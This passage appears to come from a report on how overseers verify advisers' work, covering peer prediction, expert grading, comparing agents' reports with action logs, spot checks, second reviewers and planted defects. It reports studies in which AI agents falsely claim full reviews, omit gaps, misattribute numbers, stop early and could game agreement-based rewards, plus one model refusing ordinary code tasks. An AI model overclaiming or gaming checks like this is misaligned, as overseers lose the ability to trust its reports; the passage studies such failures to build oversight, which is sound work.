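The overseer can also compare an adviser's report with a second adviser's instead of with the truth. In peer prediction, the overseer pays advisers based on this comparison. The idea is that if one adviser has investigated honestly, that adviser's report is a good substitute for the truth, and the other can best match it by investigating too. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, study the method for forecasts that take a long time to resolve.

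Suppose the manager keeps the same cheap payments, 5.26 for "approve" and 100 for "reject", but now makes them when two advisers agree. If one adviser investigates, it is still worthwhile for the other to investigate, as it was when she paid for correct advice. But if both reject every release without opening a file, each collects 100 every time.

A better rule compares how often two advisers agree on the same release with how often they agree across different releases. Suppose each adviser earns 60 when both give the same verdict on a release, and loses 60 when their verdict on it matches the other's verdict on a different release. Two advisers who always say "reject" earn nothing, because the gain and loss always cancel. Two who investigate agree every time on the same release but only 90.5% of the time across different releases, so each earns an average of 5.7, or 0.7 after the cost of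 reading.

| What both advisers do | Cheap payments for agreeing | Same-release agreement minus different-release agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 5 | 0.7 |
| Approve without reading | 5.26 | 0 |
| Reject without reading | 100 | 0 |
| Reject the half of releases with the most files | 52.6 | 30 |

*Average earnings per adviser and release, after the cost of reading.*

The improved rule still has an equilibrium in which nobody investigates, because if one adviser always says "approve", the other gains nothing by reading. But advisers in that equilibrium now earn less than they would by doing honest work. The last row is more worrying. Two advisers who base their verdicts on the number of files earn about 40 times as much as two who do the work. Their verdicts agree perfectly and vary from one release to the next, so the rule rewards them as if they had discovered something.

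Human advisers would need some way to settle on such a shortcut, and the manager could make this harder by keeping them apart. Two copies of the same language model may settle on it without contact, because they learned the same habits in training. Using models from different developers would probably reduce this risk, though the models could still share shortcuts learned from similar data.

Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to forecasts. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group, and scores higher the closer the prediction is. If everyone expects the other group to be well informed and to try hard, predicting the group's answer amounts to predicting the truth. But an adviser might find the hole in the batch endpoint and become 90% sure that the release is defective. If the adviser thinks the other group missed the hole and will say 5%, the adviser will score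 best by answering 5%, so the method discourages the report that the manager would most want.

### Asking experts to judge

When people disagree about what success means, no later event will settle whether the advice was good, so the overseer has to ask someone who knows the subject. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried this on a task close to the manager's, in which an adviser investigates a question and reports a conclusion. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had researchers who wrote the paper grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the findings because they weren't online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

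They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The question in one was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other required a detector that warns when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because new data differ from the old. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running in the OpenClaw agent software, had six days for each question, including one that the researchers added near the end. It also had $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access.

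The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the detector paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". They were confident in both verdicts. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, later tried the detector question and failed in much the same way.

An automatic check would have scored the agents well on many points. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing set-up, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion look stronger. Helper agents made up or misstated results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

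The graders objected to flaws that running the code would not reveal. The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy and thought the work added too little to earlier research. In the personality paper, the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it tested, and one of its measurements may have been circular. To spot these problems, a grader has to know which other signals were worth trying, what earlier papers had done and which choices needed a reason.

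AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agent's reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal objections among many small ones and mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside AI tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't say how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

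Expert judgement also has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Each review took an expert days. This is one reason there were only two papers, and it rules the method out as a routine source of training rewards. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

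Blind review by strangers avoids some of these biases but adds a lot of noise. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could exploit this noise by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances.

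The graders could tell from the papers alone that the evidence was thin, but only the logs showed why. The agent working on the personality question had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

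## Comparing the report with the record of what was done

An overseer who can't wait for an outcome and has no expert to grade the advice can still check whether the adviser did the work the report describes. She splits the report into claims about work done, decides what action and result should appear in the record if each claim is true, and looks for them. She then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or untraceable.

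Suppose an AI agent reports to the manager, "I read all 200 files, ran the tests, and compared the permission rules with the specification. The tests passed, and it is safe to release."

| Claim | What the record should contain | What it contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 200 files | Text from every file | Text from 163 files | Contradicted |
| Ran the tests, which passed | A test command and its result, later than the last change to the code | Both | Supported |
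| Compared the rules with the specification | Text from both documents, and some trace of a comparison | Text from both documents | Untraceable |

The agent's coverage was 163 of 200 files, or 81.5%, so it overclaimed when it said it had read them all. It may well have compared the two documents, because an agent can compare texts it has already opened without issuing another command. "Safe to release" isn't in the table because it is a judgement that no logged action could settle.

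### What the record must contain, and who should keep it

The record should include every command and its result, as the adviser received it. An agent that has only listed file names hasn't seen what the files contain, and some tools cut long files short. The record should also show the order of events, since a passed test means little if the agent changed the code afterwards. If the agent gave part of the job to helpers, the overseer needs their logs as well. Smyth and colleagues, who tested AI agents on the payments service, had to collect the helpers' logs separately because each developer's software stores them differently.

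Software outside the adviser's control should keep the record. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tracing program that runs beside an unmodified coding agent and copies the session transcript unchanged. The program also logs events as they happen, such as the start and end of a tool call, but this log can miss some of the agent's actions, so Kim and colleagues treat the transcript as authoritative. The program flags entries it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them, so a reviewer can see that there is a gap.

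### What agents claimed to have read

Smyth and colleagues made the comparison on a large scale with OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks that they published in September 2026. In each task the agent had to write a one-page brief and describe the scope of its review.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4, such as stored card numbers |
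| Review the set-up of a cloud system | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response was switched off |
| Decide whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4, including the batch endpoint |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Plan a software team's next two weeks of work from its backlog | 519 | 3, such as a backup job that failed silently |

They ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. All the files for a task fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so each model had room to read everything. The proofs filled 76% of the smallest window among the eight proprietary models, and no other task filled more than 27%.

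To measure coverage, a script looked for lines that occurred in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result that the agent could see. This test is very lenient, because an agent that searched the whole folder for "password" would get credit for every file in which the search turned up a unique line, even if it never saw the rest of the file.

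A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each incomplete review and the list of untouched files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review. When Smyth and colleagues repeated this step eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. The model was therefore consistent, though its verdicts could still be wrong.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
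|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those runs they claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, one of three GPT-5.6 models in the test. The mix of false claims and omissions also varied between models. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually failed to mention that its review was incomplete.

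An overseer can probably infer little when an agent mentions no gap. Excluding the 152 reviews that admitted one, only 366 of the remaining 988 (37%) came from runs that touched every file.

Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and said its review covered all of them, "not a sample". The defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it had not opened.

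Omissions are harder to catch by checking claims one at a time. The model GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling code doesn't show its text to the agent, and it had left 85 files unopened. A reviewer who checked only that sentence would mark it as supported. She also has to list what the task required the adviser to examine, then check what is missing.

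An honest partial review is much more useful to an overseer. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 it had not read. The record matched its report, so an overseer could have sent someone to read those 113.

The figures in the final column of the table combine different tasks and models. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file, but if agents overclaim more often on tasks with well-hidden defects, the difficulty of those tasks accounts for part of the gap. Task difficulty also helps explain the poor result for honest agents, because many of their admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to find. Agents reported a defect only 1.8% of the time when they had not received all the lines needed to identify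 it, which is more direct evidence that reading mattered.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in a different setting, where agents handle long cases on behalf of patients. Two reviewers read the agents' closing summaries without knowing how the runs had gone. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Most incomplete runs ended because the agent chose to stop, and only 219 of 1,053 reached the limit on actions.

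### What happened when agents had to delegate

An agent might solve the problem by dividing the reading among subagents, which are other AI agents it launches and directs, so that each has fewer files to read. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs, telling the agents to use subagents in half the runs and prohibiting it in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
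|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the investigation. It also reduced the number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183 out of 600, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was still incomplete, agents were less likely to disclose the gaps. An overseer who can require delegation should probably do so, and still compare the report with the record.

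### Why agents might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues' two explanations seem to call for different remedies. If graders reward convincing summaries, showing them the record would help. But it wouldn't help if the training tasks were so easy that the record and the report always matched. The developer would then need long, tedious tasks on which some runs stop early and claim to have finished.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to reduce the kind of false claims its earlier o3 model had made. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled in 93.6%. A model may learn to admit that it can't do something without learning to admit that it stopped halfway through a job it could have finished. The results don't show whether this happened, since Smyth and colleagues didn't control how OpenAI trained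 the models.

OverclaimBench also can't show how often agents overclaim in ordinary use. It has only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer, Anthropic. They keep the files private so that future models can't train on them, so other researchers need approval to repeat the exact test.

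### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

It is fairly easy to check whether an agent opened a file, because a line from that file either reached the agent or didn't. A number in a report is harder to trace because the same value can appear in many places. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in scientific papers written by AI agents. The papers came from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent studies. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity.

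The judge almost never found invented results written directly into the code. Far more often, the paper described slightly different work from what the agent had done. One agent claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment after running nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they removed settings and extraction errors, 211 were left, and 53 of these had no proper support. Only six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were in the files but referred to something else. In one paper the agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another it reported a score from the method it was supposed to beat as its own method's score. One reported result matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

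A program that merely looks for the reported value somewhere in the files will therefore approve most bad numbers. In this study it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to the matching entry in the files:

score = shared words / √(words in either place × words around the number in the paper)

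Suppose the text around the number has 15 relevant words and the file entry has five. If they share four, the score is 4 / √(16 × 15), or about 0.26. If they share one, it is about 0.06. The checker requires at least 0.12, so two shared words would be just enough.

The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749. If any of them has a match that scores at least as well, the checker doesn't certify the number, because a wrong value could have passed just as easily.

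In one example, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The words matched well and no altered value matched equally well, so the number passed both tests and the checker certified it. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it.

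Human labellers judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable. But the checker certified only 23% of the numbers in the papers set aside for the final test. Labellers could still trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in that test and 72% of those in the earlier sample, so an overseer who treated every uncertified number as false would usually be wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence as the human labellers. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Of the numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 52 passed both the model and the checker, and 51 of those were traceable. An overseer could let the checker approve what it can and use the model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should look at first.

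Keeping and searching such records takes storage and time. The checker finished on 102 of the 135 papers. Sixteen of the others came with more than the 10 gigabytes of files the researchers could store, and another 15 took too long to process.

Checking only the main results may also mislead. The AI judge examined only a few numbers per paper and rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly, but the checker certified just 14% of that model's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the model's headline figures were sound and that many of the others were hard to trace, but they would need more hand-labelled examples to confirm this. Having a program copy each number from the results file into the report would be much easier, and they think it would prevent most of the misattributions they found.

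### Conditions that nobody checked

A report that gives one short answer can also be incomplete. Suppose the manager asks an agent to find a payment provider that operates in Kenya, holds a particular security certificate and has had no data breach since 2020. The agent may name a provider after checking only the first condition.

*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this illusory completion. The paper uses another AI model to keep a ledger with two entries for each condition. The first records whether the search results satisfy the condition, refute it or leave it unknown. The second records whether the agent has affirmed the condition, denied it or not addressed it. The second entry is based on the agent's written reasoning, so it also depends on how faithfully that reasoning reflects what the agent believes.

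Comparing the entries reveals four kinds of failure, which would look like this in the manager's search:

- **Bare assertion:** The agent writes that the provider holds the certificate, although no search result mentions it.
- **Overlooked refutation:** A result describes a breach in 2022, but the agent keeps the provider anyway.
- **Stagnation:** The agent repeats similar searches, learns nothing more about the certificate, and stops.
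- **Premature exit:** The agent never considers breaches at all.

Even if the chosen provider meets all three conditions, Ko and colleagues would call the answer underverified because the agent had no evidence for part of it.

On 215 questions with several conditions, showing agents the ledger while they worked, without the entries about their beliefs, reduced underverified answers by up to 26.5% and improved accuracy by up to 11.6%. Some agents seem to lose track of what they have left to check, which can happen without any motive to mislead.

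Other researchers measure similar gaps. *SearchAtlas* (2026) maps an agent's searches to see how many of a question's conditions the agent looked up before answering, and whether it filled any in from memory. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which 76.5% of runs had search agents answering before they had gathered enough evidence.

Software can also check the work before accepting an agent's claim that it is finished. In *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill a spreadsheet with the host cities of 21 conferences but said it was done after entering eight. An automatic auditor inspected the sheet and made the agent continue until all 21 cities were there. This works well when missing work leaves visible blanks. A one-page brief on a payments service has no such blanks, so an auditor would need the record of what the agent did to find out which files it skipped.

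### Finding the evidence behind a claim

A long session can produce thousands of log entries, so a reviewer checking one sentence of the report may struggle to find the relevant ones. Kim and colleagues' LEDGER program arranges the log as a graph. It groups commands with their results, gathers these into stages such as inspecting, carrying out and validating the work, and adds links with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer can start at a claim, follow the links back to a file or test, and open the original log entry.

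In one demonstration, a coding agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and its tests passed. The agent then checked how similar functions deal with missing points in a network, added a safeguard, and ran a second set of tests. It reported one passing run in its closing message. A reviewer could use the graph to see which tests covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

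A language model groups the entries and draws the links between them, so the graph may contain mistakes even when the log is complete. Kim and colleagues recommend treating the graph as an aid and keeping the original entries available. They give two demonstrations but don't measure whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors or work faster.

It may help to divide the reading of the log among several AI judges. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that each had a narrow question, such as whether the agent followed its plan or interpreted its tools' results correctly. Together they found 267 (95%) of the 281 errors that people had marked in a set of logs, while a single judge with a general brief found at most 154. But the specialised judges agreed with human judgements only about 73% of the time on that benchmark, so an overseer would still want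 a person to check what they flag.

### When the tool gives a false picture

All these methods assume that a tool's output accurately describes what the tool did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose tools gave misleading output. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the search tool returned the message "Found 20 document(s)", although there were 4,772. The tool could return only 20 at a time, and its message didn't mention the limit. Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had read only the first million characters.

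An agent that relies on such a message may tell the user that the archive holds 20 documents from 1920. A verifier who compares this with the record will find the same number and mark the claim as supported. The answer is wrong even though the agent reported honestly and the record is accurate.

Jeffries tested how much the wording of the tools' messages mattered. He wrote 30 false answers based on messages that hid a search limit, left out the total or presented an estimate as exact, and showed each answer to three AI verifiers. They accepted the answers in all 90 checks. When he corrected the messages and left the answers unchanged, the verifiers rejected all of them.

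Agents also made fewer false claims when they worked from the corrected messages. For searches that had not shown how much text they covered, the rate fell from 100% to 8%. Some corrected messages also included instructions on how to use the information, so the extra facts may not be the only reason for the improvement. Clearer wording barely reduced another error, confusing a document's number with the number of a scanned page. Agents still made this error in 94% of their answers after Jeffries had labelled the numbers.

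Asking the verifier whether an answer is correct, rather than merely supported, isn't enough either. Jeffries tried this with 46 false answers that agents had actually given. Verifiers that saw only the tool's output still accepted nearly all of them, but they rejected every one when he also supplied the missing facts. The record therefore needs to include each tool's limits and the total number of matches, unless the verifier can gather its own evidence.

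### How auditors document their work

Financial auditors have long had to leave a record that outsiders can follow. For audits of companies listed in the United States, the rules are in AS 1215, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the working papers what the audit team did, when they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The papers must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

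Auditing rules require auditors who inspect a sample of cheques to identify the ones they looked at, for instance by number. If they examined every item above a certain amount, they can instead state the cutoff and describe the set of items it applied to. If the papers contain no sign of a required procedure, the auditors need other persuasive evidence that they carried it out, and a spoken explanation isn't enough by itself. Once the file is final, nobody may remove anything from it, and any addition must include a date, a name and a reason.

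An AI agent's log meets some of these requirements better than working papers do, because software can save every action automatically. But the log may not show why the agent took an action or which conclusion the action supports, and an outsider needs that information to follow the work. Auditors have to record those reasons and links, but they write the papers themselves, so a dishonest auditor can document a procedure that never took place. An overseer of AI agents could ask for both an automatic log and a short account in which the agent cites the log entries behind each of its claims.

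### What a complete record leaves open

Even when agents in OverclaimBench touched every file, they missed about a third of the planted defects. Part of the reason is that an agent can touch a file without reading all of it, and in 17.8% of those runs, the agent had seen less than half of the lines. But some agents also missed defects in files they had read. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra read all four defective files in full and reported only two of the defects. In a review of the cloud system, Claude Fable 5 read the file with the disabled fraud alarm and never mentioned the alarm.

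Coverage could also become less informative once developers reward it. An agent could print every file in a folder with a single command and get full coverage under a lenient test, even if it considered none of the text. Even a perfect match between the record and the report proves little if the adviser can alter the record.

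## Spot checks, repeat reviews and planted errors

A human reviewer leaves a much less complete record than an AI agent. If the manager hires an engineer to read the 200 files, she may get only a verdict and some notes. She can still test how carefully the engineer worked by rereading a few files, giving the same job to a second engineer, or planting defects and counting how many the engineer finds. Scientific conferences, airports and companies that pay people to label data use checks like these, and the checks work on AI advisers too.

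### How much a small sample can find

Suppose the engineer skipped 20 of the 200 files. Once the report is in, the manager picks 20 files at random, reads them and asks the engineer about each one. Assume for now that this always exposes a skipped file. If there are N files, the engineer skipped k of them and the manager checks n, the chance that she misses every skipped file is

P(miss all) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

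where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Her first pick avoids the skipped files with probability 180/200, her second with probability 179/199, and so on. The chance that all 20 picks avoid them is about 11%, so she has an 89% chance of catching the engineer.

The same check is much less likely to reveal that the engineer skipped one decisive file. If the engineer read everything except the batch endpoint, the manager has only a 10% chance of picking that file. She needs to check 27 files to have a 95% chance of catching an engineer who skipped 20, but 190 to have the same chance of catching one who skipped a single file.

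A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if the engineer had skipped 26 files, a sample of 20 would come back clean about 5% of the time. And the manager's questions won't always expose a skipped file, since an engineer can often guess what a file does from its name. If the engineer skipped 20 files and the manager's questions expose a skipped file only half the time, her chance of catching none of them rises from 11% to 35%.

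She can improve her odds by more often checking the files that control permissions, because a defect there would do the most harm. But if she never checks the other files, the engineer may learn to skip them.

### When the threat of a check is enough

The manager doesn't have to catch every skipped file if the risk of a penalty makes skipping a bad bet. For an adviser who cares only about average earnings, the condition is

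audit probability × detection rate × penalty ≥ cost saved by skipping

Suppose, as before, that reading every file costs the engineer 5, or 0.025 per file. The manager audits one release in ten by checking 20 random files, and she always detects whether the engineer skipped a file she checks.

| Files skipped | Effort saved | Chance that an audit catches it | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
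| 1 | 0.025 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 89% | 5.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 100% | 50 |

An audit would rarely find a single skipped file, but skipping one saves so little work that a small penalty deters the engineer. A penalty of 50 for any skipped file is enough in every row. Penalties deter only deliberate skipping, though. If an engineer overlooks the batch endpoint by accident, the manager will probably still miss the omission.

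Audits can also wrongly accuse honest engineers. To account for this, the formula has to use the detection rate minus the false-accusation rate. If 5% of audits produce false accusations, the penalty has to rise from 50 to about 53, a minor change for the manager. But one honest review in 200 then ends in a penalty ten times the cost of the work, and a careful engineer may refuse the job on those terms.

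The manager can audit less often if she raises the penalty, but the penalty can't exceed what the engineer has to lose. Organisations that don't pay their reviewers can use other penalties. The International Conference on Machine Learning, or ICML, requires a nominated reviewer for each submitted paper, and it may reject all of a reviewer's papers if they fail in their duties.

### What a second reviewer adds

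If two reviewers each find 40% of the defects and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using images that imitated mammograms. Participants searched for a letter E hidden in a tenth of the images. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71% between them.

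This looks better than expected from independent searchers, but the people in pairs also did better individually, finding 50% and 46% of the letters. Two independent searchers with those rates would together find 73%. The individual improvement may have been chance. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In a second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had actually scripted these marks, making them very reliable. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but they weren't significantly faster than people working alone. It's therefore unclear how much they relied on their partner. Still, an overseer who wants two separate investigations should probably hide the first report from the second reviewer.

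Hiding the report doesn't help if both reviewers find the same things difficult. Suppose half of the defects are obvious and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer finds 50% overall, so the simple formula predicts that two will find 75%. But they find 99% of the obvious defects and 19% of the subtle ones, or 59% overall. A third reviewer would raise this only to about 64%.

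Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier experiments in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets, and adding the second searcher did little to reduce the misses. Cymek's results are more encouraging, but nearly all the hidden letters in that task looked alike, whereas defects in a payments service can differ greatly in how hard they are to find.

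### Agreement is not correctness

Overseers often use agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be high just because one answer is very common. Suppose two engineers review 100 releases and each rejects five, but they have only one rejection in common. They agree on 92 releases, but on only one of the nine that either of them rejected.

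Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two reviewers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each engineer rejected 5% of releases at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

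But a high kappa doesn't mean the reviewers are right. Two engineers who both reject the half of releases with the most files, the shortcut that also defeated peer prediction, would have a kappa of 1. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that explains who can apply for a scheme but leaves out the deadline. If the scoring rules cover only factual accuracy, every reviewer may pass the answer, and someone who follows it could miss the deadline.

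Reviewers can also agree because they used the same tool. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, labelled text with or without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their answers towards the model's. The model also scored higher when researchers tested it against labels made with its suggestions. An overseer who sees only the labels might conclude that several people had independently confirmed the model's answers.

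Low agreement isn't always a sign of carelessness either. If one reviewer missed a line, rereading it resolves the disagreement. But if reviewers disagree because the instructions are unclear about whether a missing deadline counts as an error, the overseer has to decide that herself, because a majority vote would hide the gap in the instructions.

### Estimating what a reviewer missed

The manager can learn more about an engineer's misses if she plants defects before the review. Suppose she plants 20 defects, and the engineer finds 12 of them along with 30 real ones. The engineer found 60% of the planted defects, so if real defects are equally easy to find, the 30 are about 60% of the real total:

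real defects ≈ real defects found × planted defects / planted defects found = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

About 20 real defects would then still be in the code. Chance alone makes this estimate quite rough. An engineer who finds 12 of 20 planted defects might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would put the total number of real defects between 38 and 78.

The assumption that planted and real defects are equally hard to find is a bigger problem. If the engineer finds 60% of planted defects but only 30% of real ones, the 30 real defects found come from a total of 100, and 70 remain. A person who plants defects has to think of them first, so planted defects may well be the kind that a reviewer also thinks of.

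A second engineer can help test the assumption that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose the second engineer independently finds 25 real defects, ten of which the first engineer had also found. The first engineer found 60% of the planted defects but only 40% of these 25, which suggests that the planted defects were easier to find. With numbers this small, the difference could be luck. The 40% rate gives an estimate of 75 real defects, which is probably still too low because two engineers tend to find the same easy defects.

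### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports also plant threats because people often miss things they rarely see, and a screener may look at thousands of bags without seeing a bomb. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in laboratory searches where at most a tenth of the images contain one.

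Threat image projection, which many countries require, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system gives screeners feedback after they respond and records the share of planted threats each one detects. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

The score is useful only if screeners detect the planted threats by searching the bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats from a European airport where the average detection rate was 88%. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of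 a small purse. They found at least one of these faults in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of the images of bags.

A screener who learns to spot these flaws could get a high score without getting better at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still works because about two-thirds of the images look realistic, but they recommend fixing the rest. The 88% detection rate is probably not a good estimate of the rate for real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, though the two figures come from different settings.

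Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays of similar letters for a rare T or O. The researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, this raised detection of targets in the real displays from 68.0% to 75.6%.

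The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When they planted only one of the two target letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this. Students looked at about as many items as before, but they looked first at those that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. If the manager plants only missing permission checks, the engineer may get better at finding those but not at finding stored card numbers.

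*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying more for some targets than for others also improved detection of rare ones. But when one target carried a higher reward and another appeared more often, frequency had the stronger effect. Paying reviewers a lot for correct rejections may therefore not fully make up for how seldom they see a defect.

### Gold questions for paid annotators

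Companies that hire crowdworkers to label data often mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know. They can then reject work from people who get too many wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or about 14 for 200 labels.

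How a worker can answer a gold question determines what it proves. *Crowdsourcing for Usability Testing* (2012) suggests asking workers who test a website to report the first word on it. This would measure coverage, because it would show that they opened the site, but it would not show that they made any effort to test it.

Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, found workers who passed gold questions without judging picture quality. The workers were supposed to compare the quality of an original video with that of a processed copy. Naderi and Cutler invited back 26 workers whose earlier ratings looked suspicious and gave them four versions of the gold questions. Fifteen passed when the researchers swapped the clips or renamed the files but failed when the worse-looking clip had the larger file, apparently because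 they had been using file size to work out the answer.

Naderi and Cutler then designed gold questions whose answers workers couldn't guess from file size. Using these, they rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the workers they kept answered a separate set of hidden gold questions correctly 97.5% of the time. The new questions also changed the average rating for light compression that viewers shouldn't be able to notice, from −1.9 with the old gold questions to −0.1. Without any gold questions the average had been −1.6, so the old questions had not reduced this error.

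### Judgements written by a language model

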